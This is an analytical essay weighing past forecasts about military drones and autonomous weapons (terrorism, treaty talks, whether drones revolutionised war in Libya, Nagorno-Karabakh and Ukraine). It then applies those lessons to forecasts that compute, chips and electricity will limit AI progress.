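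Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who also develops cheap autonomous drones, called defence a hard research problem in an article for Lawfare. He wanted governments to fund many small projects early so that factories could produce working systems quickly when needed. He shared both Russell's fear of the weapon and Scharre's belief in countermeasures. These positions are compatible, because engineers may be able to build a defence and still not have it in place when an attack comes.

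### Weapons that governments gave away

Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, while Russell's side imagined a black market. Much of what has happened since fits neither view very well, because governments have deliberately passed the weapons on.

The World Economic Forum (2022) gives the Kargu as its example. A Turkish company announced this drone in 2017 with a 1.1-kilogram warhead and claimed it could recognise faces and hit targets autonomously, which is not far from the film's description. According to the UN, Kargus reached non-state forces in Libya despite an arms embargo. Two attacks on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq show the same pattern. In 2006 al-Qaeda sent men and car bombs, and guards killed the attackers before they could damage the plant. In 2019 the attackers used drones and missiles. *Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024) says that Iranian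 forces reportedly helped with the second attack and may have launched it themselves, so it is doubtful evidence of what an armed group could do alone.

In his 2026 essay, Scharre predicts that non-state groups will soon have drones that can hit targets despite jamming and without satellite navigation. This prediction differs sharply from the confident third item on his 2017 list, although it is consistent with his view that nobody could stop the crude versions.

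### Terrorists and the missing attack

Other writers shared the film's forecast about terrorism. Ware warned in War on the Rocks in 2019 that groups combining their drone experience with better AI could cause mass destruction in Western cities. A more cautious 2021 Brookings paper said that armed groups already used cheap semi-autonomous drones and that commercial AI could spread quickly to these groups and even to individuals.

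Most of Scharre's February 2018 prediction has come true. Armed groups have made more drone attacks, in more countries, and have killed American soldiers with drones. Scharre also predicted that these groups would eventually use cooperating drones, but he gave no date, so that forecast can't yet be proved wrong. In his 2026 essay, he discusses armed groups and drones at length and mentions nothing like the massacre in the film. He would very likely have mentioned such an attack, though the essay is about American military power and doesn't survey terrorism.

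If no such attack has happened, that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one were 10% a year, the chance of nine years without one would be about 39%. Breaking Defense compared the idea to hijacking airliners with box cutters, which worked on one day in 2001 and might never work again. Nobody could have estimated the risk of those hijackings well by counting the years without one.

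Two explanations fit the lack of attacks like those in the film. Scharre's would be that terrorist groups lack the organisation for a large coordinated attack, whatever they can buy. The other is that software good enough to find people unaided is still hard to get. If so, the film was premature, and the organisational barrier will matter less once software can do the pilots' work. The evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right, because no group is known to have had thousands of such drones and failed to use them. The second explanation would, however, contradict Russell's 2017 claim that the AI was "basically available".

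### The treaty

The film was made to win support for a ban, and Russell and Scharre disagreed most clearly about what a ban could do. Russell's model was the Chemical Weapons Convention. He told Crowder that anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons, but that the treaty keeps large quantities off the market, partly because companies must check who is placing big orders. Scharre objected that a ban would not stop people from converting hobby drones. Both can be right, since Russell was worried about tens of thousands of weapons and had already said that people would probably pilot a few dozen.

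Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years, by December 2027, at less than even, and that forecast looks likely to prove right. When the UN's review conference opened on 16 November 2026, Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The conference's 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an "international instrument", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition left open whether it would be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia had blocked formal treaty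 negotiations and that the talks now run to 2028.

National rules have done more than the UN talks to keep people in control, but they may not last. The Pentagon's directive, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define exactly what is appropriate. Ukraine goes further and bans drones from choosing human targets on their own in the final stage of an attack. According to Tom's Hardware, other officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy described his test indicated that the government was talking to defence companies about loosening that ban.

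## The argument that drones have not revolutionised war

Some sceptics accept that armies will use drones in large numbers but deny that drones have changed how war works. The fullest version of this argument is *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, published in *International Security* in spring 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Calcara, both Gillis and two other co-authors studied the drone-heavy wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Writing later than the sceptics of 2014 to 2018, they could already see that drones had spread.

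### Hiding and finding in the air

The argument starts from the work of Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University. In his 2004 book *Military Power*, Biddle asked how soldiers had coped with the great increase in firepower shortly before the First World War. His answer was a set of methods he called the modern system. Soldiers take cover, hide, spread out and move in small groups while other weapons suppress the enemy. Commanders defend in depth, hold reserves and concentrate forces at chosen points. Biddle argued that mastery of these methods explains victory and defeat better than technology does.

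Calcara and colleagues argued that air war went through its own firepower revolution from the 1960s, when radar and guided missiles made the sky extremely dangerous. Israel lost 50 aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 war. Since then, aircraft have had to hide from air defences while looking for targets, and air defences have had to find aircraft without giving away their positions. Both tasks are harder than the equivalent tasks on land, because an aircraft has no trench to shelter in and stands out against an empty sky, while a radar must transmit to detect anything, which reveals its position. According to this theory, a drone is another aircraft in this contest. It does well when its own side also has jammers, decoys, good intelligence and skilled crews, and the enemy lacks them.

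Enthusiasts had replied that drones are too small for radar to see. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through*, answered that small size helps much less than people assume. The distance at which a radar detects an object grows only with the fourth root of the strength of the object's echo:

R₂ ÷ R₁ = (σ₂ ÷ σ₁)^¼

Here R is the detection distance and σ is the size of the echo. A drone with a hundredth of another aircraft's echo can still be detected at 32% of the distance. Calcara and colleagues wrote in Lawfare in July 2022 that Russian fire-control radars can track a MALE drone from about 110 kilometres away. A drone with a hundredth of that echo could still be tracked from about 35 kilometres.

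The early months of the war in Ukraine supported this point. A Ukrainian pilot said that the TB2 had been very useful in the first days but was almost useless once Russia had built up its air defences. Another gave Russia a 90% chance of shooting down the Gray Eagle, a larger American drone that Washington had discussed selling to Ukraine.

### Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

Calcara and colleagues reasoned that if drones were revolutionary, they would get past air defences without heavy losses, weaker sides would turn to them when facing defeat, and close combat would become less important. The researchers looked for these effects in each war.

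In Libya, the UN-recognised government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. Turkey gave it 12 TB2s in the summer of 2019, but its opponents, who had Russian-made air defences, destroyed nearly all of them within a few months. The government recovered only after Turkey began sending missile batteries, a powerful jammer and trained people in November 2019. Even then, its opponents shot down several Turkish drones in May 2020 by switching off their radars and aiming with cameras, but this came too late to save their campaign.

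Turkey's drones did better in the Syrian province of Idlib in early 2020. Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones and jammed Syrian radars, then attacked with drones and artillery. Turkey's advantage disappeared when the Syrians stopped using mobile phones and switched to paper. Syrian forces also shot down ten Turkish drones in a few days. Calcara and colleagues noted that the Syrian government, the Kurds, Islamic State and other rebels had each come close to collapse at some point, but none had quickly built or bought drones to save itself.

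Nagorno-Karabakh was the hardest case for them, because Azerbaijan's drones destroyed so much. They attributed the destruction to Armenia's weakness and Azerbaijan's tactics. Azerbaijan spent about $2.2 billion on defence in 2020 against Armenia's $638 million, and most of Armenia's missile batteries were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s. Azerbaijan flew old An-2 biplanes by remote control as bait. When Armenian radars tracked them, anti-radiation missiles and loitering munitions homed in on the radars. The war's decisive battle, for the town of Shusha, did not depend on drones. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched through forests and ravines for five days to reach it, then fought some 2,000 Armenian troops at close range while fog kept the drones away.

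### What the three wars leave out

The evidence that large drones have not revolutionised war is strong. But according to a footnote, the article focuses on medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones, and in their follow-up Calcara and colleagues set aside smaller ones because their limited range and payload "reduce their effectiveness, at most, to the tactical level". Most of the casualties in Ukraine since 2022 have occurred at that level, where soldiers fight each other directly.

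In their section on who benefits from drones, Calcara and colleagues count loitering munitions among Azerbaijan's drones, but elsewhere they treat them as supporting weapons that cleared the way for drones. Under the second classification, a loitering munition that destroys a radar is evidence that drones need help, when it could just as well be evidence of what drones can do.

They also tested only whether drones gave attackers an advantage. If drones made attacking much harder, that could be just as great a change, but the test would not detect it.

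Two cases are difficult for the claim that drones do not help a side facing defeat. One is Ethiopia's civil war, where The New York Times reported in December 2021 that foreign drones had tipped the balance. Calcara and colleagues cite that report but do not study the war. The other is Ukraine, a weaker side that did what their test required. According to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Ukraine hugely expanded drone production in 2024 because it was short of soldiers, could not count on American weapons, and could make drones itself. Calcara and colleagues had asked why the sides in Syria used barrel bombs and ballistic missiles if drones were so cheap and effective. The most likely answer is that nobody in Syria was yet producing cheap drones by the hundred thousand.

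The theory still describes small drones fairly well if it treats the people on the ground as the ones who must hide. An army can let the enemy see a $400 FPV drone, but it has to hide the pilot. Attacks on pilots have pushed them so far back that, according to RUSI, most FPV kills in 2025 took place within 3 kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions. Finding the enemy and hiding from them therefore still matter a great deal, but a country no longer needs an advanced air force to compete at them.

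### Why CNAS called it evolution

In her CNAS study, Stacie Pettyjohn accepted that drones had transformed the battlefield but judged the change evolutionary, for several separate reasons. She could draw on two years of the Ukraine war, although her account of the fighting ends in August 2023. Some of her reasons have held up much better than others.

| CNAS's reason in February 2024 | How it stands in late 2026 |
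|---|---|
| People pilot most of the drones | Still true, though many Ukrainian drones can now steer themselves in the last stretch |
| Drones work in "stacks", each with its own operator, and few are networked | Partly true: battlefield software connects units, but real swarms are rare |
| Small payloads keep the effects local | Much weaker: cheap drones now threaten trucks 100 kilometres behind the front |
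| Each side quickly copies the other | Still true |
| Massed artillery dominates the battlefield | No longer true of casualties, most of which drones now cause |

The last two rows of the table matter most for the dispute. Neither side has won through drones because each side quickly copies the other, but this copying is weak evidence that drones are not revolutionary. Machine guns changed how infantry fought in the First World War even though both sides had them.

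CNAS's judgement that drones were doing more by finding targets than by striking them has held up better than its ranking of artillery. RUSI agreed in 2025, calling constant observation of the battlefield the most transformative element of the war. Casualty shares don't capture this, because a shell that kills someone a drone found counts as an artillery kill.

Pettyjohn wrote in the CNAS report that drones might yet reshape doctrine and organisation and become revolutionary if they became more autonomous and more widely connected to other weapons.

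### Biddle and the tank losses

In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, Biddle (2023) writes that a revolution requires "dramatic, discontinuous change", whereas armies have always updated their equipment and doctrine. SIWPS, Columbia's institute of war and peace studies, summarises his longer article in Foreign Affairs as arguing that the tools used in Ukraine are often new but have mostly not produced new results, because both sides have adapted in ways that greatly reduce the effect of new equipment.

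Tank loss rates in Ukraine have not been unusually heavy for a major war, according to an article posted by Vandenbroeck. It estimates that Russia lost between 50% and 96% of its tank fleet in the first 350 days. The lower figure comes from 1,688 losses that volunteers confirmed with photographs, and the higher one from Ukraine's claim of 3,253. Ukraine lost at least 459 of about 900 tanks. For comparison, the British attacked at Amiens in August 1918 with about 400 tanks and had six fit for action four days later, though many of the others had broken down or needed only repair.

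This is good evidence that tanks were already being lost at world-war rates before FPV drones arrived in large numbers. It is weak evidence of the drones' later effect, since drones caused less than a tenth of casualties in 2022. By the Ukrainian General Staff's count, Russia lost 3,678 tanks in 2024, or about ten a day, compared with about nine a day in the first 350 days. Up to that point Biddle's argument holds, because losses stayed at a familiar rate even with the new weapons.

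After that, Russia largely stopped exposing its tanks. RUSI reports that Ukrainian surveillance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023, but only 23 within 70 kilometres of the entire front between 1 and 24 August 2025. The two counts cover different periods and areas, and Russia later used more armour in deliberate attacks, but these factors cannot explain such a large difference. Loss rates after 2024 therefore cannot be used to test Biddle's argument.

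Biddle could reasonably reply that hiding tanks is the kind of adaptation he described. The disagreement is over how far an army can adapt before it is fighting in a different way. The modern system includes concentrating forces at chosen points as well as hiding them. If drones had made concentration impossible, armies would have kept only part of that system.

### How an attack can still work

Jack Watling's study for RUSI provides the best evidence that they have kept both halves. He watched a small number of unusually successful Ukrainian assault units and described how they capture a sector, which usually takes five to ten days. The attackers first locate the enemy's guns, jammers and drone crews, destroy as many as they can, and cut the sector off from supplies. They then wear down the defenders and use drones to stop the survivors from moving. Tanks and armoured carriers bring up infantry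 only after this, and the infantry clear the trenches with grenades. Fresh troops then dig new positions nearby.

Attackers rely heavily on drones in the early stages of an attack and less in the assault itself. They prefer to assault in bad weather or at times of day when thermal cameras work poorly, and their own jamming interferes with their drones. Tanks are also still useful. One platoon had operated the same four captured Russian tanks for over a year, although drones hit them between two and 12 times in each operation.

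Two Ukrainian commanders told Watling that attackers lost about 5% of their force in successful attacks of this kind on good ground and 10% on bad ground. In unsuccessful attacks that did not use the method, they lost up to 50%. He warns that the sample is small. The comparison is also between successful and unsuccessful attacks, so it would make almost any method look good.

RUSI's conclusion partly supports both sides of the debate. Infantry, armour and artillery still work together, as Biddle would expect. But an attack by a single company of a hundred or so soldiers now needs about a battalion of supporting units, which may mean several hundred people. Most Ukrainian units have neither the training nor the resources to attack this way. Watling also doubts that Ukraine's heavy reliance on drones is a model for NATO. Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments told him that they used FPV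 drones very inefficiently because they lacked alternatives.

### The case that the character of war has changed

Colonel Erik Davis, a US Army special operations officer, disagrees with the sceptics. Davis (2025) argued in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article for the Army War College, that the debate over whether drones favour attack or defence misses the real change. An army still needs many troops together to take or hold ground, but any large group now attracts enough drones to destroy it. He called this the "mass effect".

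He explained it with two old models of combat. Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War that when every soldier can aim at every enemy, a force's strength grows with the square of its size. If 200 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones until the smaller side is wiped out, the larger side has √(200² − 100²), or about 173, left. Concentrating troops therefore gives a large advantage.

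Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, later modelled fights between ships firing missiles, which arrive in bursts that a defender can partly stop:

losses = (accurate shots − shots stopped) ÷ hits needed to destroy one target

If ten trucks can each stop two drones and one hit destroys a truck, 20 accurate drones will destroy none of the trucks, but 30 will destroy all ten. Hughes found that a weaker fleet could destroy a stronger one if it fired its missiles first. Davis thinks drones behave like Hughes's missiles, and that troops should therefore stay dispersed until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, gather briefly to attack, and then disperse again.

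Dispersal works because the enemy has to find ten targets instead of one. The equation alone does not show this benefit, since destroying ten trucks that drive separately still takes three accurate drones each, or 30 in total. Davis's mechanism therefore depends on the same contest between hiding and finding that Calcara and colleagues treat as a continuity in warfare.

He also agrees with the sceptics that drones have not replaced tanks, artillery or people, and that they work best in combination with them. He differs mainly in calling the result a change in war's character. He goes further in predicting that drones will make many major weapons obsolete, and the battered tank platoon is some evidence against that. Adapted tanks can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage, according to RUSI. At ten hits each, stopping four tanks would take about 40 hits, or 93 launches at Jajcay's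 43% hit rate. The drones would cost about $37,000, but the defenders would need enough pilots alive and in range to launch them all in a short time, which is why attackers spend days hunting pilots first.

### Did drones decide anything in 2025 and 2026?

Drones have done more to stop front lines from moving than to move them. CSIS estimates that Russia's main offensives in early 2026 advanced 50 to 90 metres a day. The British and French advanced about 10 kilometres in 141 days on the Somme in 1916, or roughly 70 metres a day. By this measure, Biddle's claim that new tools produce old results looks very strong. However, the armies on the Somme packed hundreds of thousands of men into a short stretch of front, while Russians now often attack in groups of two to four.

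Kursk is the best example of drones moving a front line. Russian fibre-optic drones attacked Ukraine's supply routes there and helped force its withdrawal in March 2025. RUSI describes Russia using the same approach elsewhere. Russian forces push Ukrainian drone crews back and move their own weapons forward to cover the supply roads, which forces neighbouring Ukrainian units to withdraw. These gains have been slow and have come with heavy losses.

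The balance has shifted towards the defender, so Calcara and colleagues were right to reject enthusiasts' claims that drones would give attackers a general advantage. But an attacker who has to cross a kill zone tens of kilometres deep faces a much harder task than one who comes under heavy fire only in the last few kilometres.

Whether drones let the weaker side hold its ground is harder to settle. Calcara and colleagues wrote that drones alone could not make up for conventional inferiority, a claim that is hard to disprove because nobody fights with drones alone. Drones have clearly made up for part of Ukraine's inferiority, since it has held most of its front against a larger army while short of shells and infantry. Assessments differ over how much drones contributed to Ukraine's better results in 2026, but a good drone force may be necessary for its defence but not sufficient.

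Infantry have kept their role. RUSI found that Ukraine had used drones to compensate for a shortage of infantry, which left gaps that small Russian groups could slip through. It also thought that Ukraine had made Russia's task simpler by fighting with fewer kinds of weapon. Artillery has kept a role too, although it no longer causes most casualties.

### How the sceptics' claim changed

In April 2016 the Gillis wrote that the use of drone strikes would not proliferate. In December 2022, Calcara and colleagues wrote that armed drones had "already spread to many countries". The spring 2022 article includes a partial admission that drones had succeeded in conventional wars in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh "in contrast to some skeptics' expectations". Just before this, it cites the Gillis' own 2016 article as an example of scepticism about using drones in wars against capable states.

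The forecast therefore changed, from few countries using drones to many using them without overturning the balance of power. The reasoning behind it changed much less. In 2016 the Gillis thought drones needed expensive support to be effective, and in 2022 they and their co-authors still thought so. They could fairly say that their academic work was always about effective use and that only the popular articles overstated the case. The newer claim is more accurate, and it is also harder to disprove, because a sceptic can call almost any success indecisive if the war goes on.

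In July 2022, Calcara and colleagues wrote that swarms might well become a formidable threat, but that researchers should investigate this instead of assuming it, because the same advances in AI would also help air defences. Other sceptics have continued to argue that drones have not revolutionised war, as in the War Room article of August 2026.

### Evidence that would settle it

The two sides could agree in advance on a test, such as how far attackers advance in fog and storms, which ground most FPV drones. If drones are the main thing holding the front in place, attackers should advance much further in bad weather, after allowing for mud and for commanders choosing when to attack. If advances barely change, mines, shells and fortifications are probably doing more than drones to hold the front. RUSI has observed that both armies prefer to attack in bad weather, which suggests that drones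 hold attackers back but does not show by how much.

Another test of whether drones are revolutionary is whether armies reorganise around them or simply add them to existing units. Ukraine has regiments devoted to drones, and Russia has a specialist drone force and a school for drone officers. Sceptics would find it much harder to call the change routine if armies at peace, with no shortage of shells or tanks, began to treat drones as their main arm and everything else as support. Budgets and unit structures would be better evidence of this than speeches.

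The most informative evidence would come from a war in which one side had control of the air. CNAS pointed out that neither Russia nor Ukraine has achieved this, so both have had to attack from a distance. An army with control of the air could bomb drone factories, depots and crews in a way that neither side has managed. If it then broke through a drone-filled front using aircraft, armour and infantry, with tolerable losses, Biddle's view would be largely right. If it lost its vehicles long before reaching the front, as attackers in Ukraine have, shortages of conventional weapons could no longer explain such losses.

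## Forecasts about AI that rest on physical limits

Many analysts expect AI to run into physical limits. They usually cite advanced chips, electricity, data centres, and the computing power researchers need for experiments. The drone cases suggest four questions to ask about such forecasts.

- Does the limit apply to one component or to the whole task? Drone batteries hardly improved, but drones flew much further once they had wings and no longer had to come home.
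- Did the forecaster take the price from the right market? Shmuel used a Pentagon price list, while Ukrainian workshops bought hobby parts.
- Did the forecaster assume that money and effort would stay the same? The Gillis generalised from peacetime arms programmes, and then an invasion led hundreds of firms to start building drones.
- What could replace the scarce thing? Fibre-optic cable replaced the radio links that jammers were cutting.

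### Why computing power might hold AI back

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends a careful version of the argument in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI finds ways to do more research with companies' fixed stock of chips, the improved AI finds further ways, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

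Erdil still expects substantial progress in AI. He expects that next year it will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave a date of about 2045 for a slightly different milestone, software that can do everything a remote worker does.

Economists have a formula for this kind of doubt, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out. AI research needs both labour (L) and computing power for experiments (K). If they matter equally and both equal 1 today, the pace of progress is:

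pace = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If K is fixed, even unlimited labour can raise the pace to only 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. At ρ = −0.2 that limit is 32 times, close to Forethought's figure of about 30.

A ceiling of 32 still leaves room for the twentyfold speed-up in Erdil's example, but reaching that speed-up would take about 100,000 times as much research labour as today. AI researchers run on chips too, so that labour would itself need computing power. The ceiling also depends heavily on ρ. It is 4 when ρ is −0.5 and about 1,000 when ρ is −0.1. Economists have only patchy data for estimating ρ, so although the formula gives a good reason to expect a limit, it gives a poor estimate of how high that limit is.

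*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* adds a more troubling point for anyone who expects better algorithms to make up for missing chips. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use chips. In the paper's model, algorithmic efficiency A grows according to:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is spending on experiment computing, and β and λ are positive constants. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of experiment computing therefore eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

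A lab with few chips may also miss some discoveries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that some algorithmic improvements had no effect or did harm at small scale and helped only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against a software-only explosion but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably remeasure their progress every few months at close to their current scale. He says his numbers are invented for illustration and asks the companies to publish real ones.

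### How much better software has replaced chips

Chips are only one component of training a capable model, and the number of operations the training takes has been falling quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They found that the best models improved at a steady rate and that algorithmic efficiency rose about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that bought no new chips could match the results of a training run ten times as big after about 15 months.

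Estimates of this rate vary widely. An older study covering 2012 to 2023 found about threefold a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the computing needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much smaller gains when they trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 1.9 times a year. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what training a commercial model takes, and left out the later stages of training. Both could explain the smaller gains.

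The stages of training after pretraining matter a great deal. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to an OpenAI proposal to use that measure to set shared limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

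Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which he credits to fast algorithmic progress. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and worries that governments can no longer control AI by watching the biggest clusters of chips. A commenter points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more operations.

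This is strong evidence against forecasts that use the size of a training run to measure progress. It is weaker evidence about experiments, which can use more computing than the final run. Kaplan himself thinks computing may still be the most important resource for AI research.

Outsiders have tried to separate the two inputs at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing,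 and that this extra computing accounts for some of the acceleration.

Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Under this formula progress has no ceiling, and a twentyfold speed-up on fixed chips takes about 230 times as much labour instead of 100,000. Even so, he concludes that governments could slow AI by restricting computing for research. His claim that limited computing would slow progress is more modest than the claim that it would stop progress, and easier to defend.

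### Electricity, buildings and money

Electricity limits AI more in some countries than in others. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, write that China's huge construction of power plants could help it catch up with the United States. China has the power but lacks the chips, while the United States has more trouble getting power than chips.

The price of electricity is a poor guide to whether electricity will hold AI back. A top-end chip such as Nvidia's H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,200 a year, for a chip that sells for $25,000 or more. Over five years, doubling the price of power would add only about a fifth to the combined cost of the chip and its electricity. AI companies can therefore pay far more for power than households or steelworks can, and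 an analyst who assumed they had the same price limit as other industries would conclude too early that data centres had become uneconomic.

However, grid connections, transformers and turbines take years to deliver, so a shortage can delay a data centre even if its owner would pay almost any price. Companies can shorten the delay by building where there is spare power, because sending a model's answers by cable is cheap. Electricity therefore looks more like a source of delays than a fixed limit.

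Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Some of that revenue pays for more chips and buildings, so forecasters who assumed steady spending would already be wrong.

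### China's chip shortage as a test

China is the best available test of these forecasts, because American export controls have kept it short of advanced chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite photographs of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times that capacity.

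The gap between the United States and China is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that supports keeping the export controls, reaches the same ratio for 2026 using generous assumptions about Huawei's output, and expects Huawei to fall further behind in 2027. In a longer report, Epoch AI expects a shortage of memory chips to hold Huawei back first, and Huawei's processors to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

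Chinese models, however, trail by months. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) puts the lag at nine months, up from three to six until recently, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine.

Part of the explanation is that training a good model takes less computing than one would expect from the gap. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might get a third of that. At that rate, Horinger could do 10^26 operations in about six weeks. Colossus 2 could do them in three days, but six weeks is a workable time to train a model. Horinger would actually take longer, since Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs.

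Efficiency gains can also make up for a shortage of computing power, if the lab that is behind can copy them. The table shows how long a lab with a fourteenth of its rival's computing power would need to match the rival's current model.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Time to make up a 14-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 29 months |
| 6 times | Many benchmarks combined | 18 months |
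| 16 times | Catching up, low estimate | 11 months |
| 60 times | Catching up, high estimate | 8 months |

A nine-month lag fits the higher rates, which come from catching up. However, China's labs start with more than a fourteenth of the computing because they have had access to foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that China is renting the equivalent of a million H100s abroad this year, or about 12 Horingers, and will rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh also points to smuggled Nvidia chips and to Chinese models trained on the answers of American ones. China's success so far is therefore only moderate evidence that a lab can do without chips, and better evidence that a country can get round a shortage by renting, smuggling and copying.

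The United States and its AI companies moved to block all three routes in November 2026, much as SpaceX cut Russian drones off from Starlink. If Chinese models are still less than a year behind at the end of 2027, that will greatly strengthen the case that software can substitute for chips. A two-year lag would suggest that the chip shortage had mattered before the routes were blocked, but that borrowed computing had hidden its effect.

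The lag also measures only the best model that each country can train. Running a model takes chips too, so a country with a twenty-fifth of the computing could have nearly as good an AI but run far fewer copies of it. If AI matters mostly because companies can run millions of copies at once, just as Russell feared drones for their numbers, the shortage is much more serious than it looks from the nine-month lag.

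### Chips come from very few factories

Cameras, motors and radios for small drones were already mass consumer goods when Ukraine needed them, but advanced AI chips are specialized products that depend on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies make most of the fast memory used with the chips. Export controls on chips work because they only have to cover these few suppliers.

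Hundreds of workshops improved drones, but they could not do the same for chips, because a chip designer may wait a year or more to find out that a design is bad. Huawei's main hope for getting around export controls is stacking layers of circuitry, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip made this way in 2030. The drone part most comparable to an AI chip is the neodymium magnet in the motor, which Ukraine still has to import.

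AI software is more like the drones than AI chips are, because researchers can change it in days and a new method costs almost nothing to copy once it is public. The drone record is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume algorithms will not improve, but it gives little reason to expect a cheap replacement for the chips.

### How recent AI forecasts went wrong

Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had underestimated its progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an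 open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Todd says he went wrong because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Assuming that a recent acceleration will fade is close to assuming that effort will stay constant, and it was the worse mistake here.

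Few of these were forecasts about physical limits, so they don't directly refute Erdil. Most also concern benchmarks, where AI has done especially well. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. Predicting what AI can do has been harder than predicting how slowly the economy will respond. Physical limits may matter more for AI's economic effects, because each use of AI takes chips and power.

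### Hardware doubts that proved right

All the drone forecasts here concern a technology that became important, so they can't show how often doubts about hardware are wrong. Suppose sceptics dismiss 100 technologies and are right about 80 of them. If people remember half of the 20 wrong dismissals but only one in 20 of the correct ones, they will remember ten wrong dismissals and four correct ones. Sceptics would then seem to be wrong roughly 70% of the time, when they were wrong 20% of the time.

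Doubts about the US Navy's railgun held for the whole life of the programme. The gun drives a projectile along two metal rails with a huge electric current instead of an explosive. The Navy began the programme in 2005 and reached a record 33 megajoules in a 2010 test. Sceptics doubted that the rails would survive repeated firing at a useful rate, or that ordinary warships could supply the power. The Navy stopped funding the gun in 2021, after spending about $500 million. Japan fired a railgun from a ship in 2023, so the doubts may not hold forever.

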